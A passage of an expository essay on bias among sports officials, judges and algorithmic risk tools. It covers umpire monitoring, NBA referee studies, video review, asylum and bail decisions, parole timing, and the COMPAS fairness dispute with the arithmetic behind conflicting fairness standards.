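Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012), in *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, found little evidence of bias in 8.3 million pitches from 1997 to 2008, with or without cameras. They traced most of their disagreement with Parsons and colleagues to that group's use of two baselines for each pitcher, one for ballparks with QuesTec cameras and one for those without. When Tainsky and colleagues gave each pitcher a single baseline, the effect of the cameras was no longer significant.

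Using two baselines can be justified, because pitchers may have changed their style where umpires were monitored. Tom Glavine, a pitcher who relied on the edges of the strike zone, complained that QuesTec had forced him to change his. Still, a finding that depends on whether one baseline or two are used is fragile. Some of the groups are also very small. From 2004 to 2008, Black umpires called only about 2,550 pitches by Black pitchers, so a few unusual games could shift the result.

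The critics' data also have a weakness, because they record totals for each pitcher's outing rather than single pitches. Tainsky and colleagues therefore could not account for the batter or the count in their main analysis. Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, also examined the original study closely and remained unsure. This was the best-designed of these tests of scrutiny because umpires rotate, but it remains doubtful whether there was a bias for the cameras to reduce.

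### Referees who read about their own bias

Three referees work each National Basketball Association (NBA) game, and the public records that economists first used did not show which of them called a foul. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers therefore compared whole crews. Black and white players may foul at different rates, and some referees call more fouls than others. But if race plays no part in the calls, the gap between the rates at which black and white players are called for fouls should be the same for every crew.

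Price and Wolfers found that the gap varied with the race of the referees. The New York Times put their study on its front page in May 2007, and stars such as LeBron James and Kobe Bryant commented on it. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2014), Pope, Price and Wolfers treated the publicity as an experiment and compared the seasons before and after it.

| Seasons (by starting year) | Extra fouls per 48 minutes from a crew of another race | Standard error |
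|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

Players averaged about 4.5 fouls per 48 minutes in the original data, so the bias was about 4% of the total. The middle row comes from new data. If the original result had been a statistical fluke, it would probably have disappeared there, but the bias was slightly larger.

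Whether the bias disappeared after 2007 is less certain. The change of 0.230 fouls has a standard error of 0.130, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. In the raw figures, much of the change came from crews with no white referees, which worked only a small share of games. Before the publicity, these crews called 0.73 more fouls per 48 minutes on white players than on black players, while all-white crews called 0.44 more. Afterwards the gaps were 0.48 and 0.47 respectively.

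Pope and colleagues looked for other explanations for the change. The eleven referees who left or worked less after 2007 had been no more biased than the rest, and the twelve newcomers were no less biased. The share of mixed-race crews rose in the 2006 and 2007 seasons but then slowly declined, so the economists doubt that it explains the change. League administrators said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed referees' training or incentives because of it. The economists conclude that referees probably corrected themselves once they knew about the bias.

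The change may instead have come from a betting scandal. In July 2007, two months after the front-page story, news broke that the FBI was investigating the referee Tim Donaghy for betting on games, including some he had officiated. Every referee then had reason to expect closer scrutiny. If so, accountability still caused the change, but referees were responding to the fear of being caught rather than to learning about an unconscious bias.

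The NBA rejected the original finding, saying that a study by the consultants Segal Company showed no racial bias. The consultants reviewed more than 155,000 calls in 3,482 games from November 2004 to January 2007 and knew which referee had made each call. However, CBS News' *Study On Race Calls Foul On NBA Referees* reported that three outside experts found the academics' argument stronger. The NBA had refused the academics' request for its data.

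Knowing which referee made each call is an advantage, although a referee can also favour a player by not calling a foul. Different periods cannot explain the disagreement, because all of Segal's games fall within the seasons for which Pope and colleagues later estimated a bias of 0.230 fouls. Nobody outside the league could work out why the two analyses differ without the league's data.

In all four sports, the estimated bias was smaller when officials had more reason to expect it to be noticed. This agreement is some evidence of a real effect, since the four studies used different methods and examined different kinds of bias. But the change could easily be chance in halfpipe and skating, is borderline in basketball, and depends on the model in baseball. Studies that find a change are also more likely to attract attention than studies that find none. It is reasonable to think that scrutiny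 reduces officials' bias somewhat, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

### Baseball and tennis: a machine for the facts

Monitoring leaves the decision with the official, but several sports now let a machine overrule the official or make the decision alone, mostly on questions of fact such as where a ball went. A tracking system is not subject to national favoritism or crowd pressure. But someone must still define the rule in terms of measurements and decide when the machine's result counts.

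Since the 2026 season, Major League Baseball has let players challenge an umpire's ball or strike call and have a tracking system decide it. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge immediately, without help from the bench. In a normal game, a team loses the right to challenge after two failed attempts. The system therefore corrects only the errors that a player notices and thinks worth the risk. If umpires favour some pitchers, they have the most room to do so on pitches at the edge of the strike zone. Players are also least sure that those calls are wrong, so much of the favouritism could go unchallenged.

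The league had to choose which strike zone the machine would apply. The rulebook, as quoted by Tainsky and colleagues, puts the top of the zone midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform pants, and the bottom at the hollow beneath the knee. In practice, umpires called a lopsided zone, with low pitches more likely to be called strikes on the outside corner than on the inside. The challenge system, which lets players contest an umpire's call, uses a rectangle as wide as the plate, with the top at 53.5% of the batter's height and the bottom at 27%. Two batters of equal height get the same zone even if one crouches. A higher top would turn some challenged high pitches from balls into strikes. Players cannot appeal the machine's ruling.

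In tennis, the men's tour made electronic line calling standard in 2025, and Wimbledon dropped its line judges the same year. Cameras track the ball, a computer estimates where it landed, and a recorded voice announces when it is out. This removes the line judges' visual errors and any favouritism. The estimate still has a margin of error, but the system calls a ball out even if it places it only a millimetre out.

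Tennis players could once challenge a line judge's call and see a computer reconstruction, but live electronic calling replaces the line judges, so there is no human call to challenge. At the 2025 Madrid Open, Alexander Zverev photographed a mark in the clay that seemed to contradict the machine's call. The umpire gave him a warning, and the call stood.

Machines also make errors of their own. At Wimbledon in 2025, operators mistakenly switched off part of the electronic line-calling system on Centre Court. It missed three calls in one game, and there was no line judge to make them. After one missed call, the umpire ordered the players to replay a point that Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova would have won if the system had called the ball out. She lost the point, although nobody had favoured her opponent.

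### Video review at the 2026 World Cup

In football, machines play a smaller part in a more complicated decision. Video assistant referees (VAR) watch replays and can recommend that the referee reconsider a call. Before the 2026 World Cup, FIFA president Gianni Infantino said that new technology would finally end arguments about refereeing. The arguments grew, according to the Chinese journalist Zhao (赵, 2026) in *看得更清楚的AI，为何没能终结世界杯判罚争议* ("Why AI that sees more clearly failed to end World Cup refereeing disputes").

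Offside is the part of refereeing best suited to measurement. Roughly, an attacker is offside if he is nearer the goal than the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball. At the World Cup, sixteen tracking cameras and a chip inside the ball could determine the players' positions in 0.2 seconds, with a reported accuracy of 98.7%. That accuracy figure means little unless we know how many of the decisions were close, because most offside calls are easy.

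Close offside calls depend on identifying exactly when the ball was played. A player sprinting at eight metres per second covers eight centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so a slightly late frame can make an onside attacker appear offside. Better sensors can reduce this error, but they can't determine whether an attacker should be offside by the width of a toe, because that depends on the purpose of the rule.

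Under FIFA's standard for fouls, video officials should step in only when the referee has made a "clear and obvious error", and people have to judge what counts as one. In the match between Argentina and Egypt, the referee watched a pitchside replay and cancelled an Egyptian goal because of an earlier foul. He later allowed an Argentine goal without going to the screen. Croatia made the opposite complaint after two decisions went against it following video review in one match, arguing that neither original call had been clearly wrong.

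Referees also have a reason to avoid reviewing their calls on screen. Ma Ning, a referee at the World Cup, said that video officials can only make suggestions and that a corrected call affects a referee's rating. A referee who favoured one team could still help it by reviewing one incident and declining to review another, although the disputes at the World Cup are not evidence that anyone did this. Researchers would have to study which incidents officials reviewed, as well as what they decided, to detect such a bias.

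Football has no equivalent of a tennis player's challenge, as Zhao notes, so the teams at the World Cup depended on the officials to start a review. After its elimination, Croatia wrote to FIFA asking for a detailed explanation. The letter could not change the result, but accountability includes justifying a decision, which a replay does not do.

### Gymnastics and the end of the judging panel

In gymnastics, a machine would have to score quality as well as record facts. The sport's federation, World Gymnastics, has used body-tracking cameras to support its judges since 2019. The coach Rick McCharles (2026), in *Watanabe*, quotes the federation's president, Morinari Watanabe, as saying, "Our dream is to have no judges, only computers and AI awarding scores".

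McCharles would prefer that computers measure height, distance, alignment and angles, while people go on judging artistry and appeal to the crowd. This would remove the extra marks that judges give their compatriots from the measurable part of the score. The federation would still have to decide how many degrees of bend in a knee should deduct a tenth of a point, and gymnasts would need a way to dispute a measurement.

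Artistry in gymnastics is harder for a machine to score. A program trained on past scores could learn the judges' tastes, including any preference for the style of certain countries. It would then apply that preference to every gymnast, with no other judges to disagree. The usual way to detect a biased judge is to compare their scores with the rest of the panel's, which would be impossible if the program replaced the panel.

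### Fans and video review

More accurate decisions do not necessarily please the people watching. Zhao reports a survey of about 8,000 people that an English football supporters' association ran in February and March 2026. Three-quarters wanted to abolish video review. Ninety per cent thought it spoiled the experience of watching, and 91.7% thought it took away the joy of celebrating a goal immediately. Fewer than 3% thought it produced decisions within a reasonable time.

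Zhao does not say how the association recruited the respondents. If it invited supporters to fill in an open questionnaire, those most annoyed by video review were the most likely to answer, and a large number of responses would not correct for that. The 75% is therefore a poor guide to what football fans in general want, let alone fans elsewhere. The complaints are still informative because they concern delay and lost excitement, and people can want to get rid of a machine for those reasons even if they believe it makes refereeing fairer.

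## What court records and experiments show about bias among legal judges

A trial judge usually decides alone, so researchers cannot compare the ruling with other judges' decisions on the same case. Judges' overall records are also hard to compare, because a judge who refuses more asylum claims than a colleague may be harsher or may have received weaker claims. But many courts assign cases by rota or by computer, without regard to their merits. Over hundreds of cases, each judge then receives roughly the same mix of strong and weak ones, so a large difference in outcomes must come from the judges.

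Suppose two judges draw claims at random from the same pool, and one grants 60% while the other grants 20%. At least 40% of the claimants would have received a different decision from the other judge. The figure may be higher, because the judges may disagree about which claims are strong. Two judges who each grant half of their claims could, in principle, disagree about every claim.

Random assignment does not show which judge is right. It also cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share, just as a comparison within a gymnastics panel cannot.

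### Asylum claims in the United States and Switzerland

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) compared US immigration judges who worked in the same court and heard applicants of the same nationality. Except in a few special categories, administrators assigned cases to even out workloads, without regard to the cases' merits. The table gives the share of claims granted by the harshest and most generous judges in four courts.

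| Court and nationality of applicants | Lowest judge | Court average | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| Miami, Colombian | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York, Albanian | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indian | 3% | 52% | 84% |

Luck cannot explain gaps this large over so many cases. The two Los Angeles judges, for example, heard 117 and 118 Chinese applicants. The table shows only the extremes, but large differences were common. In Miami, half the judges granted Colombian claims at less than half the court's average rate or at more than one and a half times that rate.

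That threshold identifies fewer unusual judges where most claims succeed. The average grant rate for Albanians in New York was 67%, so a judge would have to grant more than 100% of claims to count as unusually generous. The three New York judges who crossed the threshold were all unusually harsh.

Differences between courts are harder to interpret. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando, but applicants go to the court that serves their home, so the two courts may have received different kinds of claims. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors knew of no reason why Orlando would attract so many more genuine refugees.

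Female judges granted 53.8% of asylum claims and male judges 37.3%, and a difference remained when the researchers held other recorded factors constant. Among asylum officers, however, who decide claims at an earlier stage, men granted a slightly higher share than women (44% against 41%). Assigning cases to judges at random does not randomize the judges' gender or earlier careers, so some other difference between male and female judges may explain the gap.

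A judge with an unusual record is not necessarily wrong, as Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out. The most generous judge in a harsh court may be the fairest. There is a great deal of noise in the grant rates, but we can't tell from them which judges are biased.

Swiss judges hear most asylum appeals in panels of three and issue a single decision without dissents, so outsiders can't see how each judge voted. Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, estimated the judges' preferences from 1,739 appeals filed in 2007. Software assigns the judges mainly by language and workload, and the same judges serve in many combinations. If panels with a certain judge grant more appeals than similar panels without that judge, the judge is probably more lenient. The language of a case can depend on the applicant's country of origin, so the researchers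 accounted for that too.

The Swiss parliament elects these judges, and most belong to a party. For comparable appeals, judges from the right-wing Swiss People's Party would have granted 4.8% and Social Democrats 20.3%. In the best-fitting model, the judge who chairs the panel decides alone in about 45% of cases and the majority decides the rest, although the data are compatible with the chair deciding alone in 17% to 77% of cases.

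Sitting in panels reduces these differences. Hangartner and colleagues estimate that 8.4% of appeals would have ended differently before another panel, assuming that judges rank appeals in the same order and disagree only about where to draw the line. If their views of which appeals are stronger were unrelated, the figure would be 26.9%. The researchers cannot tell from the data which assumption is right, but they think the truth is closer to the lower figure. For comparison, two panels that granted appeals at random, each at the actual overall rate of 19.4%, would disagree about 31% of the time.

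Judges' decisions can also shift together over time. *When Issue Salience Affects Adjudication* (2023), which covers Swiss asylum appeals decided between 2007 and 2015, reports that judges treated similar appeals less favourably when asylum was a more prominent public issue. The effect was not limited to judges from anti-immigrant parties. Comparing judges with one another at a single point in time would largely miss such a shift.

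### Race and bail in New York

In New York City, judges granted pretrial release to 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Bail judges are supposed to release people who will come back to court and, in most states, commit no new crime before trial, so this gap could partly reflect differences in risk.

Suppose that 20% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. A judge who releases 50% of these defendants and 90% of the others, regardless of race, will release 82% of white defendants and 78% of Black defendants. To tell whether such a gap reflects discrimination, researchers need to know the 20% and 30% rates. But they see only how released defendants behaved, a problem called selective labels.

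In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the rotation of judges to estimate how many defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released. In a simplified example, a judge who releases 70% of defendants sees misconduct among 20% of those released, a judge who releases 80% sees 22%, and a judge who releases 90% sees 24%. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 26%, which is the rate for the whole group. The economists estimated this rate separately for white and Black defendants. They could then compare how often judges released white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

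The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Among defendants who came before the same court at about the same time, release rates for white and Black defendants differed by 6.8 percentage points. By the most conservative estimate, the gap was still 4.2 points between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. By the same estimates, 87% of judges made decisions that had a disparate impact. The impact was larger among stricter judges and smaller among newly appointed ones.

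A more familiar method is to compare defendants with similar charges and criminal records. Controlling for these differences would have reduced the estimate from 4.2 points to 3.5. But if the police arrest Black people more readily, that discrimination can affect bail decisions through criminal records, and holding those records constant hides this part of the effect.

The 4.2-point gap measures more than prejudice. Among people who would have behaved if released, a gap in detention rates is a gap in false positive rates, which many critics of risk scores also calculate. When base rates differ between groups, even an unprejudiced judge who predicts imperfectly can produce such a gap. Arnold and colleagues built a further model to separate the causes and found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge relies on real differences in risk between groups. US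 law forbids bail judges to discriminate by race even when race helps predict risk.

These results depend on extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone, which no judge in the data did. The economists' measure of misconduct also includes rearrest, which depends partly on whom the police watch. The evidence for racial bias in particular needs stronger assumptions than the overall estimate, because the economists had to model how judges form and use their predictions.

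### Shared identity in Indian courts

Judges might favour defendants of their own religion, gender or caste, as sports judges favour compatriots. In India, such favouritism would disadvantage groups with few judges. Muslims make up 14% of the population but 7% of district court judges, and women make up 28% of those judges.

Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025), in *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, used more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018 to test whether judges favoured defendants of their own religion or gender. The court records do not state either, so the researchers trained a program to infer both from names. They then compared defendants charged under the same section of the law, in the same court and month, whose cases had gone to judges of different religions or genders.

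Ash, Asher and colleagues (2023) found that, on average, defendants did no better before a judge of their own gender or religion. This is much stronger evidence than a small study's failure to find an effect, because in the working paper they could rule out an effect of more than 0.6 percentage points. Studies with the same design in other countries had routinely reported effects of 5 to 20 points.

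Some of that contrast may come from which studies get published. The pattern of earlier results suggested that studies finding no bias were missing, perhaps because researchers abandoned them or journals rejected them. The one earlier study that found no effect also had the largest sample, 250,000 cases. Still, most of the earlier research came from the United States and Israel, where race or ethnicity may be more prominent in court, so the larger effects there could be real.

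The Indian researchers did find some favouritism when the judge and the defendant shared a rare surname, which can indicate a shared caste. Such matches are uncommon, so the overall effect was small. The working paper also reported that acquittals rose by about two percentage points during Ramadan when judge and defendant shared a religious identity, but the increase was only marginally significant. The published version reports no bias from shared religion, even in settings where identity might matter more.

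These results don't rule out other kinds of bias. If Muslim and non-Muslim judges were equally harsh towards Muslims, this method would not detect it. *The lifecycle of judicial bias* (2026), another study of Indian courts, reports that religious in-group bias varies more between judges in the same court than between districts, so opposite biases may cancel out in the average.

### Whether Texas magistrates behave like algorithms

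Judges may disagree because each follows a different rule or because they follow no rule at all. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for rules in bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. At these hearings, magistrates decide whether a defendant charged with one of the more serious misdemeanours gets a personal bond, which is a promise to return that requires no payment in advance, or needs a secured bond, which requires money. The researchers had 22,361 usable cases and studied 21 magistrates.

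The researchers described each magistrate with decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that lead to a predicted decision. For example, the first question might be whether the defendant is under 25, and the next whether there is an earlier warrant. Each tree was at most five questions deep. Because many trees fit a magistrate's record almost equally well, the researchers collected all those that performed within 1% of the best. They called a case "unexplainable" if all of these trees predicted the decision wrongly.

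About 18% of cases were unexplainable, with the share for individual magistrates ranging from 2% to 33%. The researchers removed these cases and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of them.

Much of this success comes from removing the difficult cases. Suppose the best tree predicts 780 of a magistrate's 1,000 decisions correctly, and 180 of its 220 errors are cases that no good tree gets right. Without those 180 cases, the same tree is correct in 780 of 820, or 95%, although the magistrate is no more predictable. In the actual data, the best tree reached 85% accuracy for only four of the 21 magistrates before the difficult cases were removed.

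Even 85% is a modest result, because always predicting a refusal would have matched 82.5% of all decisions. This comparison slightly understates the trees' performance, since the researchers tuned them to predict both outcomes, whereas always predicting a refusal gets every grant wrong. The filtered trees predicted both outcomes well for some magistrates. Magistrate 4's tree, for instance, averaged about 93% across grants and refusals.

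To justify the removal, Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 unexplainable cases and found a reason outside the data for every one. Some forms had contradictory boxes ticked. In other cases, the magistrate knew about charges in another county, or about details such as how violent an assault had been.

Discarding a wrongly completed form is reasonable, but the violence of an assault is the kind of detail a magistrate should consider at an individual hearing. Removing these cases removes much of the evidence that magistrates do more than apply a simple formula. The researchers also don't report a similar review of the cases the formula explained, where unrecorded details may be just as common.

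The researchers then tested consistency by pairing similar cases from the filtered data. One magistrate gave two similar cases the same ruling about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. Because most rulings are refusals, chance agreement is well above 50%. If every decision had an 82.5% chance of being a refusal, two decisions picked at random would match 71% of the time. By that standard, 76% shows only modest consistency, and 55%, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing, is surprisingly low. Large differences between magistrates' refusal rates could explain the low figure, especially because the average gives every pair of magistrates equal weight, however few cases they heard.

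The magistrates also received somewhat different cases. A program given only the case details could identify the magistrate 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance. Seemingly similar cases before two magistrates may therefore have differed in ways the data did not record. This problem is less likely to affect the New York and Swiss studies because the researchers checked that case assignment was close to random.

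A defendant's age helped predict the decisions of all 21 magistrates. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most useful facts for predicting the decisions of 12 of them. The decisions of those 12 deserve a closer look, but this result does not prove discrimination, because race may be correlated with relevant facts missing from the data.

Judges therefore behave like algorithms only in a limited sense. Short formulas can reproduce many of these magistrates' routine decisions, but the magistrates may not reason that way. The formulas also differ between magistrates, so even if each magistrate were perfectly consistent, a defendant's release would still depend partly on who was on duty. Other researchers have used simulations to study the separate question of whether a single model would decide better.

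### The parole board's meal breaks

Judges may also be inconsistent because they are tired or hungry. The best-known evidence is a 2011 paper on Israeli parole boards, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. The judges took two meal breaks a day. They granted a large share of prisoners' requests at the start of each session, but the share fell steeply as the session went on, to almost nothing just before a break. Many readers concluded that a prisoner's freedom could depend on when the judge had last eaten.

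That conclusion holds only if the early and late cases were alike. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners were also less likely to succeed, so the share of favourable rulings would fall towards the break even if the judges never tired. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. This weakens the objection, but the order may also have reflected other differences they could not measure.

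Glöckner raised a different problem in 2016, using simulations. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, and a judge who plans ahead will avoid starting a long case just before a break. Sessions with more refusals also fit in more cases. If a session lasts 60 minutes, a favourable ruling takes ten minutes and a refusal takes five, a twelfth case can occur only if the judge refuses all twelve. A plot of rulings by their position in the session would then show the success rate falling to zero by the twelfth case, even though the judge was never tired or hungry.

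Glöckner's simulations showed that the original analysis probably exaggerated the effect of fatigue, but they did not rule out an effect. The parole data therefore only weakly support the common claim that hungry judges are much harsher. A convincing test would need cases heard in random order and a fixed schedule that did not depend on the rulings.

### Experiments on sitting judges

Experiments avoid the problem of unequal cases by giving many judges the same written case, or vignette, and changing one detail at random. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich used this method in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) to test anchoring among US federal magistrate judges. All the judges read about a severely injured plaintiff and said how much compensation they would award. Some first had to rule on the defendant's request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that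 kind of federal lawsuit.

In an experiment reported in "Inside the Judicial Mind" (2001), judges decided how much to award a plaintiff for serious injuries. Some of them first ruled on the defendant's request to dismiss the case because the claim did not meet the court's $75,000 minimum. The request had no merit, since the injuries were obviously worth far more, yet these judges awarded substantially less on average than the others. Both groups had read about the same injuries, so the irrelevant number is the likely cause. This effect would be hard to show from court records, because defendants in real cases are more likely to make such a request when the claim really is small.

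Rachlinski, Johnson, Wistrich and Guthrie gave US trial judges the Implicit Association Test for *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* (2009). The test measures whether people respond faster when pairing white faces with good words and Black faces with bad words than when the pairing is reversed. Most of the white judges were faster with the first pairing, while the Black judges showed no clear preference as a group.

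The judges also decided invented criminal cases. In two of them, the researchers hinted at race by flashing words associated with Black Americans on a screen too briefly for the judges to read consciously. The words made no clear difference overall, but judges with a stronger preference for white faces on the test tended to be harsher after seeing them. In another case, which stated the defendant's race openly, white judges treated Black and white defendants about equally.

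The researchers suggest that judges can correct for their biases when they notice that race is an issue. This would fit the evidence that sports officials become less biased under scrutiny, but the support for it is weak. Only some of the judges made the harsher decisions, and psychologists have had trouble reproducing the results of many experiments with flashed or hidden cues. The equal treatment in the last case may also mean only that the judges guessed what the researchers were testing.

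A judge reading a vignette has no defendant in the room, no lawyers arguing about the facts and no responsibility for the outcome. In a real injury case, the plaintiff's lawyer would propose a much higher figure, which might offset the low anchor or pull the award too high. The experiments show that irrelevant details can influence experienced judges, but estimating how often this changes real awards or sentences would require data from actual cases.

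## How algorithmic systems are tested for bias, and against which standards

Researchers can test programs for bias more easily than they can test judges, but they must still decide which differences in treatment count as bias. In the best-known dispute about algorithmic bias, the two sides mostly disagreed about which numbers mattered.

### Four standards

The simplest standard, equal selection rates, requires a system to flag, shortlist or approve the same share of each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this standard hard to justify for predicting crime, because a tool would have to flag equal shares of groups even if they reoffend at different rates.

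A standard of equal error rates allows the share of people flagged to differ between groups. It requires that people who would not reoffend have the same chance of being wrongly flagged whatever their group, and that people who would reoffend have the same chance of being missed.

Calibration tests whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. If 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, then 60% of Black defendants with a score of 7 should too. For tools that only label people "high" or "low" risk, statisticians use a related test called predictive parity, which compares the share of people labeled high risk in each group who reoffend.

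To test whether a system treats identical cases equally, an auditor changes only the person's race or sex in a case and checks whether the result stays the same. This test does not consider group totals. A formula that never receives a person's race automatically passes the test for race, even if it uses a postcode that largely reveals the person's race.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS risk score in Broward County, Florida, where courts used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Under Florida's open-records law, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated medium and high scores as predictions of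 reoffending and checked them against criminal records for a new arrest within two years.

The table follows from their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

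ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that such a score meant about the same for both groups, as the last row shows. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis found that the score was also calibrated. An earlier Northpointe study had found that COMPAS ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups, scoring 0.69 for white defendants and 0.67 for Black defendants on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

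ProPublica's choice of cutoff does not explain the gap in false flags between Black and white defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only high scores as flags, but by ProPublica's figures, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged with that stricter cutoff.

A second claim by ProPublica is weaker. After accounting for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending, the reporters found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. But their model used only three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). COMPAS scores depend heavily on age, and Black defendants in US data tend to be younger, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. Age differences within the bands could account for part of the 45%.

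*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also describes a flaw in the dataset. ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of records if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. This inflates the base rates. It should have much less effect on the error rates, which are calculated separately for reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

COMPAS did worse on Northpointe's standard when ProPublica compared the sexes. Among defendants with a high score, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years but 47.5% of women did, so the score overstated women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. That version would presumably give a woman a lower score than a man with the same record, which violates the standard that identical cases be treated equally. A court that wants calibrated scores for both sexes may have to take sex into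 account.

### Why the standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that unequal error rates like those of COMPAS follow from arithmetic when base rates differ. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and TPR (the true positive rate) the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags.

In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives:

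false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose that the positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people each, but that 50% of one group and 30% of the other reoffend.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
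| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17.1% |

Flags are correct equally often in both groups (a PPV of 0.6), and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17.1%, matching the second group's, while keeping PPV at 0.6. But the tool would then catch only about 129 of the first group's 500 reoffenders instead of 300, making the false negative rates very unequal.

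Most of the gap between Black and white defendants' false positive rates under COMPAS comes from their different reoffending rates. If white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants, with positive predictive value and true positive rate unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%. The rest of the gap arises mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

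Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They required calibration within each group and two kinds of balance: both groups should have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who do not.

The conflict follows from a short calculation. In a group with base rate p, let b be the average score of people with the outcome and a the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so p = pb + (1 − p)a, which rearranges to p(1 − b + a) = a. If a and b are the same in both groups, two different values of p can satisfy this equation only when a = 0 and b = 1. The tool must then give everyone with the outcome a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

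All three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Chouldechova's formula allows one more exception because predictive parity is a weaker condition than calibration. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly could still miss the same share of reoffenders in both groups, but no real risk score comes close to that. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, so relaxing them slightly does not remove the conflict.

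Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the proof applies equally to human decision-makers, since it does not depend on who or what produces the scores. The bail judges in New York, who detained Black defendants more often than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, faced the same constraint. Anyone who rejects COMPAS solely because its error rates differ by race would, to be consistent, also have to reject most human judges who make the same predictions.

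The arithmetic also doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased, because a calibrated score can still be unfair. Suppose a tool scores each member of group A individually but gives everyone in group B a score of 30%, because 30% of that group reoffend. That score is calibrated, but a harmless member of group B cannot get a lower one.

Unequal error rates also have consequences whatever their cause. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants longer sentences. If the rule added 12 months, then at COMPAS's false positive rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not have. If a flag brought extra support instead, the same gap in error rates would favour the Black defendants.

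### When a program predicts the wrong thing

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute counted a new arrest as reoffending. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score calibrated for arrests will overstate how often Black defendants offend. Researchers can't easily check this, because crimes the police never discover leave no record. A similar problem in health care was easier to detect.

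Many US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software gave each patient a score. It automatically identified those in the top 3% for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

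The software predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care, so accurate predictions of their costs understated how sick they were.

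Several common tests would have missed this bias:

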